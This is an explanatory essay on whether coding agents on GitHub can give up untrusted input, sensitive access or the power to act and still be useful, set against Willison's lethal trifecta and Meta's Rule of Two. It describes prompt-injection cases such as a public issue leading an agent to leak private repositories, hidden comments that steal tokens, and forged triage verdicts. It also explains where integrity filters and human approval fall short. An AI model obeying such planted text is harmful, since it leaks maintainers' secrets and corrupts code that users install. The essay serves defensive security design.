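# Whether coding agents can drop a leg of the lethal trifecta and stay useful

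## What coding agents read, hold and change

A coding agent is a language model that reads a code repository, runs tools and writes or changes code with some autonomy. Developers first used language models to suggest lines of code in an editor. By late 2026 they also used them to sort bug reports, review other people's changes, fix bugs and help with releases, often without anyone watching each step. Much of the text an agent reads in these jobs comes from strangers. Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" and Meta's "Rule of Two" are rules of thumb against giving one agent all three of untrusted input, private data or sensitive access, and the power to communicate or change things. Coding agents seem to need all three, because their job is to read contributors' text and write code. Whether an agent could do without one of them and still be worth running depends on what each job requires.

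### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, calls the program around the model a "harness". The harness opens files, runs commands, checks permissions and keeps the model going from one step to the next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's agent, Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the harness to take an action, such as listing a directory or running the tests. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

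Models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words turned into numbers. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one query, counting both input and output. People also use the term loosely for the window's current contents. A session is one run of an agent with one context window. Each new query in Codex includes the conversation so far, with tool output, and when the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a condensed version. So a stranger's comment that the agent fetched at its third step is usually still in the window at its thirtieth, when the model picks a command to run.

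### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection is text planted in material a model reads that makes the model follow the planter's instructions instead of its user's. It resembles SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the form's contents to the database separately from the program's own command, so that the database never executes them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have an equivalent protection. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that operation marks some of them as commands and others as material to work on. David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently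 confusable deputy", meaning a program that people can manipulate into using privileges they don't have themselves.

Harnesses label the text they send to the model. A Codex prompt gives each item a role, and the roles are ranked, with the system's instructions above the user's. Developers also train models to treat tool output as information and never as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model's internal activations reflect these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the activations. Then they applied the classifier to text whose style and label disagreed. Its output mostly matched the style, so text that read like a user's request but was labeled as tool output was classified as the user's. Greater role confusion also predicted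 more successful attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, 2% succeeded where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give a mathematical version of the problem. Imagine an ideal observer who sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must guess whether it came from trusted instructions or from untrusted content, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate this observer can reach is

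½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the ideal observer is wrong 5% of the time.

The overlap is certain for single words, since "write" maps to the same vector whoever typed it. Pant and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that it also holds in the deeper layers, where the model has mixed in the surrounding context. Experiments by Ye and colleagues make that assumption look reasonable. Pant and colleagues' proof adds that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that selects tools, and that no finite amount of training can cover the endless ways of encoding the same content. They conclude that no defence working entirely inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention.

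The theorem still allows defences that work most of the time, and it does not apply when a separate program, outside the model, decides which tools may run. That exception is a large part of why security advice for agents focuses on what the agent can reach. David C likewise recommends constraining a system's actions with non-AI safeguards.

### The repository and its machinery

Most of the vocabulary comes from GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. A repository holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. Anyone can view a public repository, but only the owner and chosen collaborators can view a private one. Maintainers manage a repository. A branch is a parallel version of the files. GitHub's glossary defines the default branch, usually called "main", as the one that new pull requests and commits (saved changes) target unless somebody picks another.

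An outsider normally cannot write to that branch. Instead, the outsider makes a personal copy of the repository, called a fork, changes it, and opens a pull request. A pull request is a proposal to bring the changes into the original repository, with a discussion thread attached. When a maintainer merges the pull request, they apply its changes, and the outsider's code becomes part of the project. An issue is a bug report, suggestion or question, and anyone with an account can file one on a public repository. "Contributor text" means issues, comments, pull requests and proposed files from outsiders.

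Coding agents can read contributor text that maintainers don't see. GitHub's web pages leave out parts of an issue's source, such as HTML comments, but Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that most agents receive the source itself. Attacks hidden this way are rare, at about one in 3.3 million items by their count.

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of building and testing a project automatically whenever somebody changes it. The work runs on a machine called a runner, which on GitHub's own service is usually a fresh virtual machine. The runner can clone the repository and execute the commands that the maintainers have listed in a workflow, a file that also names the events that start it, such as a new issue or pull request. Many agents now run inside workflows. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow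 Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, collected 13,392 workflows with AI steps from 10,792 repositories. An agent in a workflow may inherit the workflow's permissions and credentials along with its files.

Those credentials are mainly access tokens and secrets. An access token takes the place of a password. GitHub creates one automatically for each job in a workflow; it works only on the repository that contains the workflow, and it expires when the job ends or reaches a time limit. A developer can also create a token by hand and give it wider access, including to private repositories. A secret is a stored value such as a password or a key for an outside service. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow file explicitly includes it. GitHub also blanks out secrets in the workflow's logs, but warns that this can fail if a program transforms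 a secret into a form the filter does not recognise.

Many repositories contain instruction files for agents. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and Anthropic recommends using it for project conventions and standing rules. AGENTS.md is a similar format that works across many companies' agents, and more than 60,000 open-source projects use it, according to its website. A typical file lists the commands that build and test the project, and agents will try to run the tests it lists. Because these are ordinary files in the repository, a stranger can propose a change to one in a pull request, and an agent that works from the proposed version may then load the stranger's words as standing instructions.

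### Four jobs in one project

Suppose a small open-source library that other programs depend on has a public repository, where strangers file most of the issues and many of the pull requests. The maintainers also keep a private repository with bug reports from paying customers and fixes for unannounced security holes. They use an agent for four jobs.

| Job | What the agent must read | What it typically holds | What it changes |
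|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting issues | The new issue and its comments; older issues, to find duplicates | A token that can write labels and comments | Labels, comments, sometimes whether an issue stays open |
| Reviewing pull requests | The description, the discussion, the proposed files and the code around them | A token that can comment and perhaps approve; a runner, if it runs the tests | Review comments and a verdict |
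| Fixing a reported bug | The issue, the code, instruction files and test output | A working copy, a way to run commands, and a token that can push a branch | A branch and a pull request |
| Preparing a release | Merged pull requests and commit messages since the last release | A token that can write to the repository; a publishing credential, if it also publishes | The version number, the changelog, and possibly the package users install |

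Sorting issues needs the least access. Wang and colleagues describe a workflow for this, adapted from one in OpenAI's public Codex repository. When somebody opens an issue, the workflow copies the title and body into the agent's prompt and asks for suitable labels. An ordinary script then applies whatever labels the agent returns. The task requires no private files. But agents often have more access than their task needs. Nakibly and Babo note that agents on GitHub commonly receive a token, and that those running in CI have a shell (a tool for running arbitrary commands) and often the workflow's secrets as well. GitHub's product for such automations, Agentic Workflows, is stricter by default. It gives the agent read-only permissions unless configured otherwise and keeps sensitive credentials in separate jobs. GitHub (2026) opened it for public preview on 11 June.

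A review agent reads much more outside material, because the contributor wrote the code under review, including its comments and file names. If the agent runs the tests, it also runs a stranger's code. It produces a few comments and a verdict, but some review agents can also formally approve a pull request. Even when an agent can't, a busy maintainer may rely on its review.

Fixing a bug takes the widest range of actions. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that can explore code, edit it and run tests in a temporary environment. It can change only one repository per task, works on one branch at a time, and opens a single pull request. A session lasts at most 59 minutes. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that a firewall restricts the agent's internet access and that the agent can push only to certain branches.

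By default this agent sees only the repository it is working in, but maintainers can connect it to outside tools and data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The library's maintainers have an obvious reason to do so, because a public bug report often matches something a customer has already sent them, and the customer's version may include the detail that makes the bug easy to find. But the connection also puts a stranger's issue and a customer's private report into the same context window. Nakibly and Babo cite a demonstration in which a malicious public issue led an agent connected to GitHub's MCP server to leak private repositories.

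Release preparation may still expose an agent to contributors' own words in titles, descriptions and commit messages, though it looks safer because the maintainers have already accepted everything that goes into it. The scope of the job also varies a lot. In *Meet the Workflows*, de Halleux describes an agent called Changeset that manages version numbers and changelog entries and proposes its changes as pull requests. An agent that also published the package would need a credential for the registry from which users download it, and its mistakes would reach everyone who installed the new version.

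### What counts as useful

An agent is useful here if it completes the job for the people it is meant to serve without a person redoing the work. A maintainer who has to rewrite the agent's fix is redoing the work, but one who only reads and merges its pull request is not, since a human colleague's pull request would also need review. Likewise, an issue-sorting agent saves very little work if somebody has to reread every issue and correct the labels.

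A library's coding agent is meant to serve outsiders as well as maintainers. If the maintainers let it handle only issues they filed themselves, they shut out most of the hostile text but also lose most of the reason for having the agent. A stranger who reports a crash still has to wait for a person to look at it, so the agent is less useful even if it perfectly handles every issue it accepts.

Published figures capture only part of this. GitHub shows organisations how many of the agent's pull requests they merged and the median time to merge. de Halleux reports that maintainers merged 22 of the 28 pull requests Changeset proposed, or 78%. Merge rate is a sensible starting point for bug fixes and release chores, but a maintainer may have rewritten half of a pull request before merging it, and a rejected one may still have saved someone time. The rate also leaves out requests the agent never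 took up, so restricting an agent to insiders could raise its merge rate while it served fewer people.

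## The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Both rules of thumb start from the assumption that nobody can rely on a model to ignore instructions planted in the text it reads, so they limit the damage an agent can do once an attacker has taken it over. This approach is older than language models, and Meta named its Rule of Two after a rule for browser programmers.

### A browser rule from 2019

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has a guideline called *The Rule Of 2*. Code that handles data from the internet may have at most two of three properties: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe language and high privilege. Unsafe languages include C and C++, in which a small mistake can let a malicious file corrupt the program's memory. A program has high privilege if, for example, it can do anything the person at the keyboard can do. The Chrome security team generally refuses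 new code with all three properties.

A programmer can drop the unsafe language by rewriting the code in a memory-safe one such as Rust, or drop the privilege by running the code in a sandbox, a walled-off process that can do very little. They can also accept input only from a source whose identity they can verify cryptographically. A sandboxed process can also convert a complicated file, such as a PNG image, into something as simple as raw pixels, so that the privileged program never touches the original.

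Developers can't fix a language model the way they can fix unsafe code by rewriting it in Rust. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* tell developers to assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output. They also rule out using a model to clean up untrusted data. In effect, a model always has the "unsafe language" property, so its developer has to choose between untrusted input and privilege. In a Hacker News discussion of Meta's rule (November 2025), the commenter gs17 similarly concluded that the real choice for agents seems to be between untrustworthy inputs and sensitive systems.

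### Willison's trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", published his rule on 16 June 2025. According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an attacker can easily trick an agent into giving away private data if the agent combines

- access to the user's private data,
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images could reach the model, and
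- the ability to communicate externally in a way that an attacker could use to steal the data.

Besides sending email, external communication includes requesting a web page, loading an image or showing the user a link to click, because the web address can carry stolen information. In Willison's coding example, GitHub's MCP server supplied all three parts of the trifecta in a single tool, and data leaked through pull requests.

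Willison was writing mainly for people who plug tools from different makers into one agent. When researchers reported such attacks on finished products, the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route through which data could be sent out, but no vendor can do that for a set of tools that users have combined themselves. He was also suspicious of products that promise to detect attacks, because stopping 95% of them is a failing grade in web security. He advised these users to avoid combining all three legs of the trifecta.

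An agent with all three legs is open to data theft, but an agent with only two is not necessarily safe. The trifecta also does not cover an attacker who wants to slip a flaw into the library's next release, a limitation that Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called its one problem. He seems to have developed the trifecta independently of Chromium's rule. In August 2025, two months after publishing it, Willison (2025) noted in *Chromium Docs* that Alex Russell had pointed out the resemblance.

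### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, credits both Chromium and Willison. It applies until researchers find a way to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. In the meantime an agent may have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
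- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a file, a label or a database record. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must not run autonomously and needs at least supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. An attacker sends a spam message telling the assistant to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. The developer can stop this by letting the assistant read mail only from trustworthy senders, which removes [A], or by running it somewhere with no real data, which removes [B]. The developer can also remove [C] by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft.

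[A] is more or less Willison's untrusted content, but the other two properties are wider than his. [B] includes sensitive systems as well as private data, and Meta's diagram lists production settings and source code alongside user data and company secrets. [C] includes any change of state. Having the trifecta is therefore one way, but not the only way, for an agent to have [A], [B] and [C].

This difference matters a lot for open-source projects. For example, an agent that prepares releases for a public library might read contributors' commit messages and have write access to the default branch. Every file in the repository is public, so, leaving aside the agent's own credentials, there is no private data to steal and the trifecta does not apply. But other people's programs depend on that branch, which makes it a sensitive system in Meta's sense. The agent therefore has all three of Meta's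 properties and needs a supervisor.

*The Design Principle That Could Make or Break Enterprise AI Adoption* (Walker, 2026) reports a looser version of the rules from Adel El Hallak, who manages agent products at NVIDIA. His "lethal trifecta" is unfettered internet access, an internal knowledge base and a coding terminal, and he advises, "Two of those three, no problem." But an agent with internet access and a terminal can read hostile pages, change files and send data out. If the terminal also gives it access to a private repository or a powerful token, the agent has [A], [B] and [C] even without the knowledge base.

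### The eight combinations

An agent can have or lack each of Meta's three properties, which gives eight combinations. The examples use the small open-source library whose maintainers also keep a private repository of customer reports.

| Properties | A coding agent that fits | Does the trifecta predict data theft? | May it run unsupervised under Meta's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answers a maintainer's programming question from the prompt alone | No | Yes |
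| [A] | Summarises a stranger's issue for a maintainer | No: it has no private data | Yes |
| [B] | Explains private code that the maintainers wrote themselves | No: it reads no attacker's text | Yes |
| [C] | Starts a new project in an empty sandbox from a maintainer's description | No | Yes |
| [A] and [B] | Compares a stranger's issue with customer reports and shows a maintainer the result as plain text | No: it has no route out | Yes, at lower risk |
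| [A] and [C] | Tries out fixes for a stranger's issue in a throwaway sandbox with internet access and no credentials | No: it has no private data | Yes, at lower risk |
| [B] and [C] | Fixes private code using only what the maintainers wrote, then pushes the fix | No: it reads no attacker's text | Yes, at lower risk |
| [A], [B] and [C] | Reads strangers' issues, looks up customer reports and opens public pull requests | Yes | No |

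Small details can change the answers. The agent that compares an issue with customer reports has no way to send data out only because the maintainer sees plain text. If the maintainer's screen also loaded images from addresses the agent wrote, an attacker could plant text that gets the agent to put a customer's details into one of those addresses, and loading the image would send them out.

A "no" in the theft column doesn't rule out other harm. An agent with [A] and [B] can't push anything, but a stranger's text might cause it to report to the maintainer that a malicious patch is harmless. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's response among the lower-consequence results of prompt injection. That seems right for a travel assistant that recommends a bad hotel, but less so for a code reviewer, whose response is its whole product and may decide what a maintainer merges.

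### What counts as one session

Meta counts the properties over a session, and a new session starts with a fresh context window. Counting them separately at each step would miss the danger, because a stranger's comment is still in the context window when the agent later receives a push credential.

Starting a new session clears the context window but keeps files, branches and saved notes. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's issue in one session and writes a summary to a file. A new session, with access to customer reports and permission to push, then opens that file. It appears to have only [B] and [C] because it never saw the issue. But under Chromium's guideline the developer has to assume that the stranger controlled the summary, so the new session also has [A]. Willison's 2026 posts on prompt injection describe an attack on the coding tool Cline that crossed between two workflows in a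 similar way, through a shared cache.

In the Hacker News discussion, a commenter called jFriedensreich proposed taint tracking, in which anything an agent writes after reading untrusted input would also count as untrusted, even in later sessions. In *Agents Rule of Two*, a set of notes on Meta's post, the security blogger mbgsec asks whether [C] includes changes to an agent's own internal state, which matters once agents keep a scratch pad between runs. Meta's definition leaves the question open. Taint tracking would also cover the condensed history that Codex substitutes when a conversation grows too long. A model wrote that history from the same untrusted text, so condensing a conversation can't count as starting afresh.

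An agent may also switch from one permitted combination to another within a session, if the order is right. In Meta's example, it starts with [A] and [C], using the internet, and then makes a one-way switch to [B], gaining access to internal systems and losing the ability to communicate. This works because an attack requires the agent to read planted text, then get hold of something sensitive, and then send it out or act on it. After the switch, planted text may still be steering the agent, which can now read private files but can't send them out.

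The reverse order would fail because an agent that read the customer reports first and then swapped that access for internet access would still have their contents in its context window. Restoring communication later in the session would be just as bad.

With the switch, the library's agent could look up an unfamiliar error online and download the packages it needs, then lose its network connection before it opens the customer reports. A person or an ordinary program would then have to collect the finished patch, which might contain private details. But Meta's example mentions disabling only communication, which is half of [C]. If the agent can still write to the internal systems after the switch, planted text can make it corrupt them without sending anything out. For a coding agent, a safe switch has to remove that write access too.

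### Supervision as an exception

Meta's rule allows an agent to have all three properties if a person supervises it, an exception that Willison's original post doesn't include. But Meta also treats human approval as a way to remove a property. Its travel assistant makes reservations and pays deposits, yet Meta classes it as having only [A] and [B] because a person confirms each action. The assistant could equally be described as a supervised agent with all three properties.

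The two descriptions suggest different levels of safety. If an agent has no credential for pushing code, planted text cannot make it push, however careless the maintainers are. If it pushes whenever a maintainer clicks "approve", safety depends on that click. Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail because a user blindly confirms a warning. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion, ares623, expected this to be common because a person with a heavy workload would "just rubber stamp everything".

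### Meta's own coding agent

Meta gives one example of a coding agent, a hypothetical "High-Velocity Internal Coder" that writes and runs code across a company's internal infrastructure. It keeps [B] and [C] because it needs to access and change some production systems to solve meaningful problems. Its developers also want to run it at scale with very few human interventions, so it has to give up [A].

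The developers control [A] with what Meta calls "author-lineage", filtering every data source that enters the agent's context window by who wrote it. People review material that the filter blocked by mistake and can give the agent access to it, but they don't have to approve each of the agent's actions.

Meta does not explain how to establish who wrote something, and mbgsec's notes call this "very difficult" because most commits are unsigned. Anyone can enter any name in a commit's author field, whereas a cryptographic signature ties the commit to somebody's key. Chromium requires that kind of proof before it treats a source as trustworthy. A company that applied the same standard would have to block its coding agent from reading most of the code in an ordinary repository.

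Signatures would not settle the matter either, since the person who commits a text may not have written it. If an employee pastes a customer's email into a bug report, the system treats the employee as the author of the customer's words. A commenter called wj raised a version of this problem on Hacker News, asking whether a company should trust its own customer database. Willison answered that anything an attacker might be able to fill in is untrusted. wj pointed out that any customer database that has ever stored an email would then be untrusted, although businesses regard it as their most reliable source.

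The library's private repository has the same problem. Its customer reports are confidential and come from outsiders, so opening one gives an agent both [A] and [B]. A developer therefore can't sort every data source as either "private" or "untrusted", because these reports are both.

The example is still useful for describing a company where employees write nearly everything the agent reads. It fits open source poorly, because the same filter would keep the library's agent from ever seeing a bug report from a user.

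### The dispute over untrusted input and changes of state

Meta's diagram originally labelled every overlap between two properties "safe". Willison welcomed the rule in his post of 2 November 2025, largely because [C] covered harmful actions other than theft. He then added an update objecting to the label on one pair, because an agent with untrustworthy input and the power to change state can do harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data. He also noted that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. ArcHound, a commenter in the Hacker News discussion, disliked the word "safe" because managers hoping to save money might take it as permission to drop other security work.

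Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta who co-wrote the post, replied in the same discussion that [B] covers access to any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. He said an agent without [B], such as one in a tight sandbox or cut off from production, can write and communicate freely, but "not with any systems that matter". He accepted the complaint about the label, which Meta changed to "lower risk". He wrote that the rule was "a minimum bar" for deterministically preventing the worst results of prompt injection, and was never meant to describe a sufficient level of security.

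Ayzenberg's definition resolves Willison's objection but makes the rule less clear. If [B] covers every system that matters, an agent can have just [A] and [C] only if nothing it can change matters. An agent that reads strangers' issues and pushes to the library's default branch therefore has all three properties, and the rule covers the case where a stranger gets it to write a flaw into the code. But a developer who remembers [B] as "private data" will look at a public repository, find none, and conclude that the agent may run unsupervised. Even Willison, who read the rule closely, thought that agents with only [A] and [C] could do real damage.

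Ayzenberg also defined sensitive systems by their effect on the agent's user. A corrupted release mostly harms the people who install it, who are not the agent's users in the ordinary sense. The maintainers would presumably regard such a release as a disaster, so it makes sense to count the library's branch and its published package as sensitive, but developers have to make that interpretation themselves.

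Pull requests are harder to classify. Suppose an agent works on a public repository, has no access to secrets, and can only propose changes. It seems to lack [B], because its branch affects nobody until a maintainer merges it. But if the maintainer merges its work after only a glance, the agent can in practice write to the default branch.

### The argument that every useful coding agent is unsafe

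Many people who work with coding agents doubt that they can do without any of the three properties. Nicky Pike of the software company Coder put it flatly in slides for a 2026 conference talk. Pike (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Has Keys to Production*, says that every useful coding agent has all three parts of the trifecta at the same time. With Meta's broader properties, the argument goes like this:

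1. The job requires untrusted text.
2. It requires access to something worth protecting.
3. It requires acting on the world.
4. No model reliably refuses injected instructions.

Therefore an unsupervised coding agent is either unsafe or less useful than it could be.

"Unsafe" here means that one successful injection could do serious harm, with nothing outside the model to stop it. An agent can be unsafe in this sense for years without anybody attacking it.

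The strength of the first premise depends on what counts as untrusted. Issues and pull requests from strangers do. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a harness for coding agents, uses a much broader definition. When a developer starts a session, the harness trusts only the developer's request, the system prompt and the user's private settings. It treats every file in the working repository and the output of every command as untrusted. By that standard, Meta's internal coder has [A] as soon as it opens a source file, and no coding agent could drop [A]. Under Meta's looser standard, an agent that reads only colleagues' work could avoid [A], provided that somebody can tell whose work it is.

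Under Ayzenberg's definition, the second and third premises nearly merge, because changes worth having usually end up in something people care about, which is then worth protecting. Under Willison's narrower trifecta, the second premise is easier to deny, since an agent on a public repository may need no private data. Willison wrote in June 2026 that the route for stealing data is the easiest leg to restrict without making a system far less useful. That is less reassuring when a coding agent works on a public repository, because the branch or comment that delivers its work can also expose a secret to anyone who looks.

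Meta's rule explicitly depends on the fourth premise, and would no longer apply if models became reliable enough. There is some sign that they are becoming more reliable. Willison reported in August 2026 that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against Claude Code in its "auto mode", though he wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, however, he described a new attack whose discoverer put its success rate at 80%.

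*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives a reason to expect prompt injection to remain a problem even with better training. It argues that many attacks rely on a false claim that, if true, would make the requested action appropriate. One example is an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. If an agent can't check the approval, any fixed policy will lead to mistakes, because acting on such claims sometimes means obeying an attacker and ignoring them sometimes means refusing a legitimate request.

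The argument is informal, and it is weaker where the agent can check a claim. GitHub records which account wrote each comment, so a harness can verify that a maintainer approved something. Technical claims are much harder to verify. If a stranger writes in an issue that a test is wrong, or that a fix needs a particular new package, the agent often has to rely on that claim to make any progress. An agent that disregarded all such claims would be safer but would fix fewer bugs.

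Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also assumes that one session must do the whole job. The premises concern what a job requires, while Meta's rule limits the properties of a single session. A bug fix may need a stranger's issue, a private report and a push to the repository without any one session needing all three. The developer would then have to pass information between sessions without passing on the stranger's instructions, and Chromium's guideline rules out using a model to sanitize it first.

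The argument also does not establish how much usefulness an agent would lose. An issue-sorting agent can give up access to private files it never opened and work as well as before, but a bug-fixing agent that stops reading outsiders' issues can no longer do most of its job.

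## Dropping untrusted input

Whether a coding agent can drop untrusted input depends on its job and on how the project classifies the text in its repository. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* guide for its Agentic Workflows warns of hidden instructions in issues, pull requests, comments and code, and of compromised packages.

The easiest way to sort this material is by author. GitHub records each account's standing in a repository, such as owner, invited collaborator, past contributor or no association. That standing is harder to fake than the name on a commit, since a stranger can't post an issue from a maintainer's account without breaking into it. The lockdown setting in Agentic Workflows filtered by author alone, showing the agent only items from people who could push to the repository.

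Authorship is a poor test of whether to trust code, because outsiders may have written much of an open-source project. It matters more whether a maintainer has vetted the code. Merging a stranger's patch is an endorsement, meaning a trusted party's decision to treat untrusted material as trusted. The project's users then run the patch.

Some of the text an agent reads comes from outside the project. When the agent runs the tests, the output may include messages from a package that the library depends on. When it looks up an unfamiliar error, it reads whatever the web page contains. No maintainer wrote or merged this text, and it has no GitHub author to check.

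### How integrity filtering works

Agentic Workflows are already common. *GH-AWTrace* (2026) collected 25,014 of them from 5,051 repositories. GitHub ranks content at five levels, and its integrity filtering hides some of it from the agents in these workflows based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has accepted it.

| Level | Content at this level |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, by any author |
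| Approved | Text by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from within a public repository rather than from a fork; everything in a private repository; recognised bots |
| Unapproved | Text by contributors and first-time contributors |
| None | Everything else, including text by people with no association with the project |
| Blocked | Text by accounts that the maintainers have blocked |

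The filter works in four steps:

1. The workflow's author sets a minimum level, which can be any except "blocked". If the author sets nothing, a public repository gets a minimum of "approved" and a private one gets no filter.
2. When the agent requests something from GitHub, a gateway between them assigns each returned item a base level, using its author, whether it is merged and whether the repository is private.
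3. The gateway adjusts that level. Maintainers can raise an item to "approved" by adding a label they have chosen for the purpose, or raise everything from a named user. A refusal label lowers an item to "none" and overrides both. If the maintainers have switched on reactions, a thumbs-up from an owner, member or collaborator also raises an item, and a thumbs-down lowers it. Nothing raises a blocked user's text.
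4. The gateway removes every item below the minimum, logs the removal and passes the rest to the agent.

The model plays no part in this filtering, so planted text can't manipulate it into letting something through. A condition written into the prompt is much weaker. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a workflow whose prompt tells the agent to act only on issues that are assigned to Copilot and have a certain label. That agent can only add labels, so a mistake would do little harm. But the model itself checks whether the conditions hold, so the design has not dropped the untrusted-input leg.

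GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from the company's research group, explains the formal model behind the levels. In decentralized information flow control, every agent and every item has a set of integrity tags, *I*, and a set of secrecy tags, *S*. An agent may read an item only if

*I*(item) ⊇ *I*(agent) and *S*(item) ⊆ *S*(agent)

The first condition is that the item has at least the level of vetting the agent requires. The second is that the agent has clearance for every secret in the item. Both conditions reverse when the agent writes, so an agent with clearance for a private repository could not post to a public issue.

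### What the filter leaves open

GitHub does not yet enforce the secrecy half of the model. Agentic Workflows track where private data goes but don't stop it, so GitHub Next lists leaks between repositories among the things integrity filtering cannot prevent. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes such a leak, which the security firm Noma named GitLost. Assigning an issue started the workflow, and the agent could read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones. Text in a public issue led the agent to post private contents in a public comment.

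The filter also can't stop an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account, because everything posted from that account counts as approved. GitHub Next relies on other protections, such as the firewall and limits on what the agent can write, to contain the damage.

Restricting who may start an agent does not filter what it reads, though the two are easy to confuse. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes et al., 2026) examined 9,265 agent workflows in active GitHub repositories. Among those that an issue or comment can start, 85% restrict who can trigger them. This keeps strangers from running up the bill or giving the agent orders directly. But when a maintainer starts the agent on a stranger's issue, the stranger's text still enters the context window.

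### Jobs that can do without strangers' text

A refactoring agent reorganises existing code without changing what the code does. The agent can work at the "merged" level, as GitHub Next recommends, and lose nothing, because the code it needs is already in the project. The maintainers would have to put the task in the workflow file, since a minimum of "merged" hides even maintainers' own issues.

Preparing a release is nearly as easy, since the agent mainly needs to know what has changed since the last version. But the "merged" level covers the whole pull request, including its description. A maintainer who read every line of code may have only skimmed the description, and would not have seen an HTML comment hidden in it. A cautious project could give the release agent only the code changes, but the changelog would be less informative.

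An issue sorter can't drop untrusted input and stay useful. GitHub's *Example: Automated Repository Maintenance* recommends a workflow called Repo Assist as the first stop for new issues because it sees all incoming content and so ignores nothing. But the same page sets Repo Assist's minimum to "unapproved", which hides text from anyone with no prior relationship to the project. That normally includes someone who installs the library, hits a crash and files their first issue. The sorter would skip the reports that maintainers have no other reason to notice. It has to run with a minimum of "none" to serve these people.

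Code review has a similar problem. GitHub Next recommends the "merged" level for review as well as refactoring, but at that level an agent can't see open pull requests. The advice makes sense for an agent that audits code already in the project. An agent that reviews outsiders' pull requests, however, has to read them before anyone has vetted them. A maintainer could add an approval label first, but that would mean vouching for the code before the agent had reviewed it.

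Developers also automate these jobs most often. Ogenrwot and colleagues classified 38.4% of the workflows in their sample as review and 34.4% as triage, against 5.7% as implementation. They inferred these tasks from the workflow files, and some of the review agents may see only teammates' work. Even so, most agents in this sample seem to do jobs where a strict author filter would shut out some of the people the project serves.

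### How often strangers attack

Maintainers whose sorter reads everyone's issues will want to know how many issues contain attacks. Microsoft (2026) reports seeing injection attempts in public repositories that use several vendors' agents, but does not count them. Nakibly and Babo tried to count injection attempts, but included only those in text that GitHub's pages don't display.

Nakibly and Babo collected all 95 million public GitHub issues and pull requests opened from June to September 2026. They added about 47.6 million items from GH Archive, a partial public record of GitHub activity, to extend the study back to August 2025 and include comments. When they searched a month of data for suspicious phrases, 116 of the 123 candidates were false alarms, mostly ordinary English or people discussing prompt injection. So they looked for concealment instead.

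About 4.9 million items contained hidden text. A fast language model flagged 34,448 of them as possible instructions to an agent, and a stronger model kept 13,141. Of these, 7,890 were excluded because their hidden text came entirely from the project's own issue or pull request templates, which GitHub copies into each new item. People reviewed the remaining 5,251 and confirmed that 2,281 contained text aimed at AI agents.

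Only 43 of these were attacks. In two thirds of the total, projects were coordinating their own agents through hidden notes, and the rest were mostly instructions to agents about what not to touch or how to write their reviews. Of the items that reached manual review, the stronger model had labelled 1,019 as attacks, but only 32 were, and it had given 11 real attacks a milder label. These errors are a good reason not to let a model decide which issues another model may read.

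Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in issues and four in pull requests. They had three kinds of goal:

- 19 tried to steal the agent's secrets, such as access tokens.
- 16 tried to use the agent for a side job. Eleven of these came from one account, which filed bait issues in its own repositories asking any visiting agent to star its projects.
- 8 tried to forge the agent's verdict, for example by telling a triage agent that somebody had already cleared the issue.

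Seventeen attacks targeted a project's issue-sorting agent, five targeted an agent in continuous integration, and two targeted a review agent. The other 19 targeted any agent that read them. Nine named the target's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently read the workflow first. Six sent data to services that security researchers often use to test whether an attack works, so some of the attackers may have been researchers looking for flaws to report.

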